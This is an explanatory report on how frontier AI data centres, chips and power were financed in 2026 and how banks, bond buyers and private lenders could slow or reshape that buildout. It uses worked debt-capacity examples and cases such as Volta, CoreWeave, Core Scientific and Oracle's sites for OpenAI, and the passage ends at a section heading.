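# Can lenders and investors restrain the buildout of frontier AI computing?

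## How is frontier AI computing capacity paid for?

Frontier AI computing capacity consists of the data centres, electricity supply and specialised chips that a small number of companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. These frontier AI developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Early in the expansion, most of the money came from the profits of large technology companies. By 2026, banks, bond buyers, insurers and investment funds were adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They might therefore be able to influence the pace of the expansion by refusing credit, attaching conditions to it, or declining to renew debts that fall due.

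Lenders have the most influence over projects that cannot start without a loan and the least over companies that can pay from their own earnings. The industry has many of both. The richest builders are the hyperscalers, the cloud companies that build data centres at the greatest scale: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and, by some counts, Oracle. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are younger companies that rent out AI computing power, and they carry far more debt for their size. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use from hyperscalers and neoclouds.

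### From the land to the chips

OpenAI, for example, neither owns the buildings it uses at a campus in Abilene, Texas, nor borrowed the money to build them. According to *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*, an April 2026 Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times, the developer Crusoe took out about $10 billion in loans for the original site. Oracle rents the site and sublets it to OpenAI under a $300 billion contract that also covers several other sites. So OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays Crusoe, and Crusoe pays the banks. The loans do not appear on Oracle's balance sheet, but a banker deciding whether to lend to Crusoe has to judge whether Oracle will keep paying rent and whether OpenAI will keep paying Oracle.

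A developer starts with land, whose value depends on access to electricity. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's guide for investors, notes that projects finished in 2022 took five years from requesting a grid connection to operating, compared with less than three for those finished in 2008. Some developers therefore provide their own power, from sources such as gas plants or fuel cells. Some finance it separately, with power-plant lenders funding the generators and commercial property lenders funding the data centre. Former cryptocurrency miners such as TeraWulf and Cipher Mining moved into the business because they already had sites with power. Cleary Gottlieb calls power, not capital, the main constraint on construction. If that is right, some of the projects that lenders refused to fund would have been delayed anyway, waiting for a grid connection. The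 guide came out in September 2026, though, a month before investors began to sell AI-related bonds in earnest.

The next expense is the shell, the building with its electrical and cooling equipment but no computers. Cleary Gottlieb puts its cost at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt, or $21 million to $31 million with chips and servers included. At that rate, a complete one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) campus would cost $21 billion to $31 billion. JPMorgan's forecast implies a higher cost of about $46 billion per gigawatt. Its analysts expect the industry to spend $7 trillion building 151 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026).

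Banks often fund this stage with a short-term construction loan, which the developer plans to replace with longer-term debt once the building is finished and a tenant is paying rent. The banks rely on the lease. Hyperscalers frequently sign triple-net leases, under which the tenant covers property tax, insurance and maintenance as well as rent, so most of the rent can go toward loan payments. However, many projects have only one large tenant, and it may be hard to find another for a building designed for the first.

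The chips may have yet another owner. A colocation company, which rents out space for other companies' computers, supplies the powered shell, and the tenant brings the servers. Chips also go out of date long before the building does. Cleary Gottlieb puts their average life at seven years but notes that some people think it could be as short as three, so anyone lending against chips wants the money back fairly soon. *A SpaceX 44 milliárd dolláros chipügylete mintát adhat az egész AI-iparnak* (Világgazdaság, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how SpaceX financed Nvidia processors in late 2026. A company created for the purpose issues bonds, buys the processors and leases them to SpaceX for roughly five years, and the rent repays the bonds. JPMorgan's analysts think that by 2031 chips could need four times as much financing as the powered shells that house them.

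A hyperscaler may choose not to own a data center site even when it could easily borrow in its own name. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* opens with Hyperion, the Louisiana campus for which Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced a $30 billion deal in October 2025, and describes how such deals usually work. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake in a joint venture, and the investment firm takes the majority, often borrowing part of the money for its stake. The joint venture owns a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created solely to hold the project's land, building and equipment. The hyperscaler then rents the site from the SPV and usually bears the cost if construction runs late or over budget. Meta owns 20% of its Louisiana and Texas projects under this kind of arrangement. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of hyperscalers'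 capital spending, puts the two projects' expected cost at $41 billion and lists Meta's rent as starting in 2028 for Texas and 2029 for Louisiana.

### The sources of money

The simplest source is a company's own cash. Nobody outside has to approve the spending, although shareholders may object afterwards. A company can also sell new shares, which raises money it never has to repay but leaves existing owners with a smaller percentage of the company. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

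A corporate bond is a loan split into tradable pieces, and the whole company owes it. Bondholders therefore have recourse to the company, meaning they can claim against everything it owns and earns, not just the data centre their money paid for. If one Alphabet building stood empty, Alphabet's bondholders would hardly be affected. Rating agencies sort bonds by the risk of default, and many insurers and pension funds keep mostly to the safer band, called investment grade.

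Bank loans are more flexible than bonds. A bank can release the money in stages as equipment arrives (a delayed-draw term loan) or lend for a few months until the borrower sells bonds (a bridge loan). The banks that arrange a loan for a large project usually plan to sell parts of it to other lenders, which is called syndication. A later section covers how close those lenders already are to their limits.

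Private credit comes from investment funds and insurers that lend directly, outside the banks and the public bond market. White & Case estimates that private lenders typically charge 1.5 to 2 percentage points more interest than banks charge for construction debt. Borrowers accept the higher rate because private lenders will design a loan around an unusual project.

Asset-backed securities are bonds that pay investors from the income on particular assets, in this case data-centre rents or chip lease payments. In the autumn of 2026, five-year data-centre securities with a single-A rating paid an average of 2.57 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, according to trade-association figures in Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*.

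SPVs can use most of these kinds of debt, but their lenders have a different claim. An SPV has no other business, so its lenders have recourse only to what it owns and to the rent its tenant has promised. They make up for that with collateral, which is property they may seize and sell after a default. Debt with collateral can be much cheaper for the borrower than debt without it. Reuters reported, in a story CNA carried on 2 December 2026, that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which have no collateral behind them, yielded around 17.5%. CoreWeave's next loan facility, with Nvidia chips as collateral, was expected to yield 7% to 7.5%. The borrower is much the same in both cases, but the chip lenders have a claim on the most valuable assets ahead of the bondholders.

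Lenders to an SPV may also ask for a backstop, a third party's promise to cover part of the debt or the lease if the tenant stops paying. The chipmaker Broadcom has provided backstops for Anthropic. A separate company raises the debt, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backstops most of the debt (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, 2026). Investors can then rely more on Broadcom's finances than on Anthropic's, though this moves the risk to Broadcom rather than reducing it.

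SPVs are attractive partly because of how they are accounted for. Cleary Gottlieb says these structures let hyperscalers build without raising the debt ratios on which their credit ratings depend. UA.News' *Space company SpaceX raises $44 billion for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026) reports that the rating agency KBRA expected the debt for SpaceX's chips to stay off the company's balance sheet, but a KBRA representative added that SpaceX would have to recognise the related liabilities once the leases began. A developer that has signed a lease it cannot cancel effectively owes the money, as far as its other creditors are concerned.

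### How much companies spend and borrow

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's tally of their October guidance. Amazon accounts for about $220 billion, Alphabet for $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for $135 billion to $145 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some newspaper totals are a few billion lower, probably because Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit. The sums cover everything these companies build, including Amazon's warehouses, but AI is the reason for the growth.

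The four companies' income has not kept up with their capital spending. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish comparison of their accounts, reports $496.7 billion of capital spending and $498 billion of cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026. That left $1.3 billion, down from $144 billion a year earlier. These figures exclude the companies' considerable existing cash savings. Still, Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in those nine months, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025, and both began to look for outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentioned Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout as early as June.

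Published totals for AI debt in 2026 differ because they count different things. The broadest, from the financial data company LSEG, is more than $500 billion of AI-related debt issued by the start of December, including $279 billion from hyperscalers, CNA reported. That hyperscaler figure is more than two and a half times what the same group issued in bonds in all of 2025. Goldman Sachs's total of $296 billion, which Korea JoongAng Daily reported, also covers hyperscalers' bonds, so it should be compared with LSEG's $279 billion. A slightly different list of companies would be enough to explain the gap. JPMorgan's $368 billion covers investment-grade bonds from AI-focused companies worldwide, whether or not they are hyperscalers. It excludes the bank loans behind a site like Abilene and the riskier bonds of a company like CoreWeave.

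In August, 31 AI and data-centre companies had $576 billion of bonds outstanding, according to JPMorgan figures reported in ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). This total includes bonds from earlier years, whereas the other totals cover a single year's new borrowing. In the same analysis, JPMorgan estimated that hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of high-grade bonds. The market for asset-backed securities is much smaller. Together with commercial mortgage-backed securities, American data-centre deals came to $21.9 billion up to 6 November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

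None of these totals measures what developers and hyperscalers have promised to pay for capacity later. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of other obligations and leases that had not yet begun, according to a company statement cited in Fitzgerald's tally. Such promises matter to credit because a builder or an SPV can borrow against a signed contract.

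The most commonly cited longer-run estimate is Morgan Stanley's. According to the Wall Street Journal, the bank's analysts expect big technology companies to spend $3 trillion on AI through 2028 and to generate enough cash to cover only about half of it. Cleary Gottlieb reports what seems to be the same forecast as $2.9 trillion for data centres worldwide, with $1.5 trillion left for outside capital after the hyperscalers' cash flows. The second version fits 2026 better, when the four biggest spenders could still just about cover their own spending. On that version, a large part of the shortfall would belong to the companies building for OpenAI and others like it. Both totals now look low. JPMorgan's analysts expect AI-related capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off, which would put the total for 2026 through 2028 well above $3 trillion.

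Companies are expected to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds for AI in 2027, plus $65 billion of riskier debt and $25 billion to $35 billion of securitised products. Developers raise money for large projects years ahead, so much of the 2027 buildout is already funded, and the money raised in 2027 will mainly be for 2028. If lenders stopped now, most of the data centres planned for 2027 would therefore be unaffected.

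### Which developers need outside credit

Alphabet and Meta could keep building without selling securities, though more slowly, because their advertising businesses still generate enormous sums. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relayed the Financial Times, reported that free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) in the third quarter of 2026 was minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta. It also reported that Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

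Anthropic has little need of a bank loan for now, but its suppliers do need lenders. Anthropic held $131.7 billion at the end of June, and the listing added $79.4 billion. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has spent very little of what it has raised and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Its computing commitments are much larger than its cash. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the deals in the prospectus to roughly $800 billion, a sum that mixes firm minimums with upper limits and estimates. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters had reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, with about 80% payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware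 puts the five largest deals at $103 billion a year once everything is delivered. Anthropic's cash would cover about two years of that, before counting any revenue. On the supplier side, Anthropic's leases with Broadcom come to about $161 billion in rent over five years, and special-purpose vehicles have to borrow to buy the chips.

SpaceX builds computing capacity for its own use at its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, and also rents capacity to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so the contract is rather weak support for long-term debt. El Balad's *أيلون ماسك يقترض 40 مليار دولار لشراء رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that SpaceX raised $86.2 billion from its listing in June and $25 billion from corporate bonds a few days later. The chip financing added about $44 billion, bringing the total to roughly $155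 billion in half a year. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua.

OpenAI has postponed its own stock market listing until 2027. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft. For its largest new sites, OpenAI relies on Oracle and on developers who borrow heavily, and those developers' lenders are ultimately betting on OpenAI's growth.

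| Developer | Who builds and owns the capacity | Main sources of money | Dependence on outside credit (a judgement from the facts at left) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Alphabet, mostly for itself | Operating cash; planned sale of $85 billion of securities | Low: credit mainly affects speed | Fitzgerald; Finance.ua |
| Meta | Meta, plus joint ventures in which it owns 20% and rents the site | Operating cash; investment firms' money in the joint ventures; planned sale of $95 billion of securities | Low to moderate, and rising | Fitzgerald; Finance.ua |
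| Anthropic | Cloud companies, neoclouds, SpaceX, and SPVs that own chips | Share sales and revenue; suppliers' borrowing, with Broadcom's backstop | High but mostly indirect: its suppliers are the ones who borrow | Hindustan Times; Tom's Hardware |
| SpaceX/xAI | SpaceX builds the sites; an SPV owns many of the new chips | Share sale, corporate bonds, chip leases, rent from Anthropic | High: the 2027 plan far exceeds the money raised in 2026 | El Balad; Finance.ua |
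| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, and developers such as Crusoe and Vantage | Investors' money and revenue; Oracle's and the developers' borrowing | Very high: its largest new sites rest on other companies' debt | Hindustan Times; capefearadvisors |

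## How can a lender stop, delay or reshape a project?

A lender has the most power over a data centre before it pays out the loan and when the loan falls due. In between, it has a claim on the project's rent and equipment but little say in what the developer does, unless the developer breaches the contract.

### Approving the loan

Before approving a construction loan, a bank assesses whether the project will open on time and earn enough to repay it. ProSight's *What Lenders Need To Underwrite in AI Data Centers*, an article for bankers, recommends checking that the site has secure power and water, that the budget allows for replacing outdated equipment, and that the operator knows the business. It also advises looking closely at how long customer contracts last and whether revenue depends on a few customers.

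A bank can use these checks to reshape a project as well as to reject it. It might withhold approval until the developer has a firm grid connection or a tenant with better credit. A missing permit can also delay a loan. New York has paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres for up to a year, and a bank would have little reason to fund a site there in the meantime, whatever it thought of AI.

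A bank that refuses at this stage loses only the fees and interest it would have earned. But the developer can take the same plans to another bank or a private credit fund, so a single refusal usually only delays the project, unless other lenders have the same doubts.

### How much debt a project can carry

A bank that says yes still has to decide how much to lend. It usually starts from the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash a project earns in a year divided by the interest and principal due that year. At a ratio of 1.3, the project earns $1.30 for every dollar it owes, so its cash could fall by 23% before it missed a payment. At 1.6, its cash could fall by 37.5%. If the project makes equal payments every year, the most it can borrow is

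D = (C / R) × [1 − (1 + i)^−n] / i

where D is the debt, C the yearly cash flow, R the coverage ratio the lender requires, i the interest rate and n the number of years. C / R is the largest yearly payment the lender will accept. The rest of the formula converts that payment into the sum it can repay, with interest, over n years.

Suppose a project costs $10 billion and earns $1.5 billion a year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that an AI campus costs $41 billion per gigawatt, so this project would have a capacity of nearly 250 megawatts. A lender that charges 6% interest, requires annual earnings of 1.3 times debt payments and wants repayment over ten years would lend about $8.5 billion, and the owners would have to provide the other $1.5 billion. A more cautious lender might charge 9% and require 1.6 times, which would cut the loan to about $6.0 billion and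 raise the owners' share to $4.0 billion.

| Interest rate | Required coverage ratio | Years to repay | Debt supported | Equity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.3 | 10 | $8.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 9% | 1.3 | 10 | $7.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 6% | 1.6 | 10 | $6.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 9% | 1.6 | 10 | $6.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 6% | 1.3 | 5 | $4.9 billion | $5.1 billion |

In this example, raising the coverage ratio reduces the loan by more than adding three percentage points of interest does. Halving the repayment period reduces it by more than those two changes combined. This is a problem for anyone borrowing against chips, because lenders want chip loans repaid within a few years.

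The stricter terms could kill the project even though the lender is still offering the loan. On the easier terms, the owners keep about $350 million a year after paying the lender, a return of about 19% a year on their $1.5 billion if the project has no value after ten years. On the stricter terms, they keep about $560 million a year but have to invest $4.0 billion, so their return drops to about 7%, while the lender earns 9% and takes less risk. Any value left in the site after ten years would raise the owners' return in both cases, and a developer with a strong tenant could ask for more rent. Without leftover value or higher rent, few investors would put up the $4.0 billion.

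### Why a lender may refuse instead of charging more

A lender that rations credit turns down borrowers who would willingly pay more, so it decides whether the project goes ahead, whereas a lender that raises its rate leaves the developer to decide whether the project is still worth building. Rationing can seem odd at first, because a bank that thinks 9% is too low for the risk should be able to agree on a rate with a developer who offers 12%.

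In *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981), the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained why a lender might turn borrowers away instead of charging them more. Suppose a bank makes one-year loans of $100 and cannot tell its applicants apart. Half have safe projects, which always repay but cannot afford more than 10% interest. The rest have risky projects, which can afford up to 15% but fail one time in ten and leave the bank with nothing. At 10% everyone borrows, and the bank gets back $104.50 per loan on average. At 14% the safe borrowers leave, and the bank gets back only $102.60. Even at 15% it gets only $103.50. The bank therefore does best to keep its rate at 10% and reject some applicants if it doesn't have enough money for all of them.

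Stiglitz and Weiss also argued that higher interest rates encourage borrowers to take more risk. A borrower with limited liability keeps the profit if a gamble succeeds, while the lender bears much of the loss if it fails. The more interest the borrower owes, the less attractive a safe, modest profit becomes. A neocloud paying a high rate might buy chips before any customer has signed a contract to use them.

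The theory only partly fits data centres. A lender to an SPV can read the lease and look up the tenant's credit rating, so it knows far more than the bank in the example, and it can take the chips as collateral. A new company with no record of repaying debt is closer to the borrowers that Stiglitz and Weiss had in mind. But lenders worry most about whether AI companies' revenue will grow fast enough, and the developer doesn't know that either.

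Banks also refuse loans for simpler reasons. A concentration limit caps how much a bank may lend to one borrower or sector, whatever interest rate the borrower offers. Another reason is that a higher rate increases the yearly payments in the formula above, so past a certain point it makes default more likely and gives the lender less protection.

### Selling the loan to other lenders

After a bank approves a loan, the lenders it hopes to sell the loan to can still demand changes. This happened in October 2026 to Volta Infrastructure, a neocloud that two former executives of the investment firm Brookfield had founded earlier that year. Volta was raising $5 billion for a project at a data centre that the Bitcoin miner Bitdeer operates in Tydal, Norway. It wanted $3.7 billion to buy about 36,000 Nvidia processors and $1.3 billion to pay its rent to Bitdeer. Anthropic had already signed a six-year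 contract with Volta worth $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*.

Banks that arrange a loan like this often underwrite it, promising the borrower the full amount whether or not other lenders buy the loan. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan, Goldman Curb Exposure on $5 Billion Volta AI Loan Sale* reports that the two banks underwrote only the $1.3 billion for rent, not the loan for chips. They were cautious because in 2022 interest rates rose quickly, and banks could sell loans they had promised to fund only at a large loss. If investors had rejected the chip loan, Volta would not have received the money, and Anthropic might have had to look for the capacity elsewhere.

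Investors had several reasons to hesitate. Volta had never borrowed in this market. The debt was also unrated, which made it hard for collateralised loan obligations to buy. These funds, the largest buyers of this kind of debt, pool many companies' loans and sell securities backed by the pool. Anthropic's contract also left a rather thin margin for repayment. It brings in about $1.7 billion a year, while repaying $5 billion evenly over the same six years, at roughly 10% interest, would take about $1.15 billion a year. That would be a coverage ratio of about 1.45 before Volta paid for rent, electricity or staff.

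The investors bought the debt, but on better terms than they were first offered. According to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors*, the banks had first offered it at 97 to 98 cents on the dollar, with interest 6.25 to 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate. They sold it at 95 cents, with interest 6.5 points above the benchmark. Volta receives $4.75 billion and owes $5 billion. It would have received $100 million to $150 million more at the price first offered.

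Volta also accepted new conditions, including a penalty for early repayment, which discourages it from replacing this expensive loan with a cheaper one as soon as its finances improve. Before the sale, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that the deal contained a credit-rating provision, which they took as a sign that lenders were nervous. Under the final terms, the interest rate changes if Volta obtains certain ratings. The rate presumably falls if the rating is good, which would give Volta a reason to show its finances to a rating agency. A rating would also allow more funds to buy the debt.

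The reported conditions set what Volta pays and how well its lenders are protected. None of them limits the size of the data centre, slows its construction or restricts what Anthropic may do with the chips. A lender could ask for such terms, since a loan agreement can contain almost any promise both sides accept, but Volta's lenders apparently wanted a safer and more profitable loan to the same project.

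Lenders had been much more eager a few months earlier. In May, CoreWeave (2026) announced a $3.1 billion chip loan. Investors had tried to buy more of it than was on offer, and the pricing moved by half a percentage point while the banks were selling it, presumably in CoreWeave's favour.

### Paying in stages and enforcing covenants

A lender that pays out a construction loan in stages can stop paying partway through. Each time the developer asks for more money, it typically has to show that the work is on schedule and that it has met the terms of the loan. If it cannot, the lender may withhold the next payment.

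A lender that uses this power risks losing money, because a half-built data centre is poor collateral. Suppose it has paid out $4 billion of an $8.5 billion loan and the grid connection is late. Stopping would leave it with a claim on a building that earns nothing, whereas it may still be repaid in full if it continues. So it will often prefer to charge a fee, ask the owners for more equity and keep lending. A lender's control also depends on how much of the loan it has yet to pay out. Whitcombe reported for the cryptocurrency news site Coinspeaker that the data-centre company Core Scientific took $925 million at once when it signed a $1.125 billion loan in November 2026. The lenders could attach conditions to only the remaining $200 million.

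Delays hurt the developer even when the lender does nothing. Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* puts the usual wait for an American grid connection at 24 to 72 months. On the $8.5 billion loan in the example, a year without power would cost about $500 million in interest, with no rent to pay it. The developer would then need its lender to wait for payment, and the lender could ask for something in return.

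Covenants extend the lender's influence beyond construction. These are promises in the loan agreement, such as keeping the coverage ratio above a certain level or taking on no further debt. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can usually demand immediate repayment, even if the borrower has never missed a payment. Breaches are common. Nini, Smith and Sufi found in 2012 that about 15% of non-financial public companies could be in breach in a given year.

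Lenders seldom shut down a borrower that breaches a covenant. *Sophisticated Borrowing Constraints and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Ebsim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) models a breach as giving creditors influence over the company's decisions, which they use to make the company more valuable rather than simply cutting off its credit. The model matches how investment and earnings behave around real breaches, and in it tighter covenants do not deepen a downturn. If lenders to AI companies act the same way, a neocloud that broke a covenant might have to sell some sites or cancel an expansion, but it would keep its busy data centres open because their revenue repays the loan. Creditors of an SPV with one building and one tenant have less to reorganise, but they might stop its spare cash from going to the owners or look for a new tenant.

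### Repaying one loan with another

Many AI loans fall due before the project has earned enough to repay them, so the borrower has to borrow again. This refinancing, or rollover, gives lenders a second chance to say no. They can decline to lend again without showing that the borrower has broken any promise. Banks refused to renew loans to South Africa in 1985, when much of the country's foreign debt was short-term.

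Core Scientific took out its bridge loan to cover construction until it sells project bonds, a sale it expects to complete in early 2027. The interest rate starts at 3.5 percentage points above the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the usual benchmark for loans in US dollars. This spread rises by 0.25 points after 90 days, 0.5 points after 180 days and another 0.5 points after 270 days, reaching 4.75 points. The whole loan falls due in November 2027.

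The rising spread gives the company only a modest reason to hurry. Together, the three increases would add about $11.6 million a year to the interest on $925 million. *Core Scientific Adds $600M Credit Facilities as AI Buildout Accelerates*, in The Energy Mag, puts SOFR at about 3.7% in late August, and at that level the rate would rise from roughly 7.2% to 8.4%. The deadline is much more dangerous. If bond investors are unwilling to buy in early 2027, Core Scientific has until November to persuade them, find another lender or negotiate an extension, and any lender it approaches in October will know that it has no time left.

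Borrowing was cheaper for Core Scientific in the spring. A loan it announced in March 2026 carried a spread of 2.5 percentage points, and the next month it sold $3.3 billion of secured notes, according to Cooley's *Core Scientific Secures $600 Million Senior Secured Credit Facilities* (2026). The March and November loans may have different collateral, so the extra point on the November loan is only a rough measure of how much lenders' attitudes had changed.

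The delayed-draw loan that CoreWeave (2026) closed in August, known as DDTL 5.5, has a different weakness. CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years at 5.5 points above SOFR, but the customer contracts behind the loan last only about three years on average. The contracts behind its earlier chip loans ran until the debt was due, whereas these lenders accepted the risk that customers would leave before the debt is due. CoreWeave presented this as a sign of confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips, and investors again wanted more of the loan than was available.

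If CoreWeave drew the full amount and repaid it in equal yearly payments, it would still owe about $1.2 billion after three years, and would then have to renew its contracts or find new customers for three-year-old chips. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* notes that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. CoreWeave has the same problem with its buildings, where it rents space for 15 years or more but rents it out to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for shorter periods, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*.

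Lenders soon became less generous. The yield on one of CoreWeave's five-year bonds rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous*. The higher yield shows roughly what CoreWeave would pay on new unsecured debt, but it doesn't change the interest on its existing debt. Loans against chips were still available, and a group of banks arranged one of $4.3 billion for CoreWeave at the end of November, Whitcombe reported. The rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers could struggle to replace loans due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*.

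Refusing to refinance a finished data centre does not shut it down. If the owner defaults, its creditors can take over the building and the chips, and they will want a paying tenant as much as the old owner did. AI developers might then rent the capacity for less. The refusal would do more to slow the next data centre, because the old owner would no longer be able to build it.

### How one missed payment spreads

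A lender can be hurt by another lender's refusal to lend. Core Scientific's main AI customer is CoreWeave, which in 2024 signed 12-year contracts for space in its data centres. If other lenders refused to refinance CoreWeave and it stopped paying rent, Core Scientific would lose much of the income its own lenders rely on. Investors in the planned project bonds might back out even earlier, as soon as they doubted that CoreWeave would keep paying. Core Scientific would then have trouble repaying its bridge loan.

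Van Nieuwerburgh and Su (2026), in *Clouds of Credit*, tried to measure this kind of spillover. According to a summary by Market Business News, they mapped the financial obligations outstanding in mid-2026 among companies whose contracts link payments across the industry. In their modelled expansion, debt pays for nearly 60% of the cost. They then tested what would happen if AI raised productivity by much less than expected. Private losses were roughly 30% lower when the model did not let missed payments spread among the key firms.

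In the model, about 70% of the losses would have occurred even if no company's missed payment had hurt another. Low productivity reduces income across the industry at once, so lenders lose money on their own borrowers. The remaining 30% is still a lot for a bank that has checked only its own borrower. The test does not estimate how likely AI is to disappoint in this way. It also starts from weak productivity rather than a lender's refusal, so the 30% does not measure how far the damage would spread if a lender cut off one company.

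Van Nieuwerburgh and Su also found substantial equity behind the existing debt. Shareholders would bear the first losses, which might contain the failure of a single small borrower. But the modelled expansion relies more heavily on debt, so this protection would weaken as the industry grew.

Guarantees can stop one missed payment from causing others, as long as the guarantor can pay. Broadcom's backstop for Anthropic's chips is one example. Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom* describes another, in which Google backs lease payments that the neocloud Fluidstack owes to TeraWulf. But if many tenants ran into trouble, the same few guarantors would have to pay on all their guarantees at once. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that off-balance-sheet obligations at the largest AI companies could exceed $3 trillion. *Top 10 Risks of the AI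 Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes him as adding that a significant share came from strong companies indirectly supporting projects that involve weaker ones. The $3 trillion is a maximum that also includes energy contracts and the companies' own leases, so it greatly overstates what they would owe if a few tenants failed.

*The AI investment race*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, uses company accounts and disclosed deals to model the links between AI firms. In its model, one firm's failure can spread to others, especially when the network depends on a few companies. AI hardware has few other uses, so forced sales push down its price, and the resulting losses grow with the amount of debt.

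Lenders may react before anyone misses a payment. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), a University of Chicago study, describes how long-term promises to buy computing power raise the value of the companies that receive them, which lets those companies borrow and build more. If investors begin to doubt the promises, valuations fall, companies can borrow less and refinancing becomes riskier. A bank's refusal to lend could start this decline if other lenders took it as a sign that the tenant was in trouble, but they might ignore it if they knew the bank had only reached an internal limit.

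## Why did banks reach their limits on Oracle's data centres for OpenAI?

Oracle is the tenant at most of OpenAI's new data centres, although they have several developers. According to Hindustan Times, three of these developers, Crusoe, Vantage and Stack, had borrowed about $66 billion by April 2026 for four sites in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico. All four were for Oracle, which needed them to fulfil its $300 billion contract with OpenAI. Even a bank that spread its loans across all three developers therefore depended on Oracle's rent.

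### What caps a bank's lending to one company

Since 1863, US law has limited how much a national bank can lend to one borrower. The limit is a share of the bank's capital, which is the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Congress raised it from 10% to 15% in 1982, according to the Federal Register (1995). The current rule, *Lending limits* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a bank lend another 10% if it holds readily sellable collateral that is always worth at least as much as the extra loan. Such collateral could include government bonds but not a half-built data centre.

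The Basel Committee writes international standards that national regulators then adopt. Its *Large exposures* (2019) limits a bank's exposure to one company to 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mainly common stock and reserves. The same cap covers a group of connected companies, which *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* defined as companies that depend on each other and would probably fail together.

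Suppose a large American bank has $200 billion of Tier 1 capital, and $230 billion of "capital and surplus", the broader measure in the US rule. Its limits for a single borrower would be:

| Limit | Share of capital | Most the bank could lend |
|---|---|---|
| US legal limit | 15% of capital and surplus | $34.5 billion |
| US extra allowance, with readily marketable collateral | 10% of capital and surplus | $23 billion more |
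| Basel large-exposure limit | 25% of Tier 1 capital | $50 billion |
| Internal limit (assumed) | 3% of Tier 1 capital | $6 billion |

The 3% figure is only an illustration, since banks seldom publish their internal limits, but a cautious bank would set its limit far below the legal ones. The Basel Committee designed its cap to keep a bank solvent if a large borrower suddenly failed, and a bank's managers want to do much better than stay solvent. Losing $50 billion on one company would wipe out a quarter of this bank's core capital.

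Banks' internal limits may also count more loans together than the legal limits do. US rules would not treat Oracle, Crusoe and Vantage as one corporate group, because that requires majority ownership and Oracle does not own Crusoe or Vantage. A regulator might still link two projects that depend on rent from the same tenant. Many banks do this themselves, because their internal rules cap exposure to a single tenant as well as to a single borrower.

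The $38 billion that Vantage borrowed for its Texas and Wisconsin sites shows how quickly a bank could use up an internal limit. The Edge Singapore, reprinting Bloomberg, named seven banks that were leading or underwriting the loans in October 2025. If they had split the debt equally, each would have held about $5.4 billion until it found buyers. The bank in the example would have had only $600 million left under its internal limit for all of Oracle's other sites, though it would still have been far below either legal limit.

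### How much banks have lent to AI

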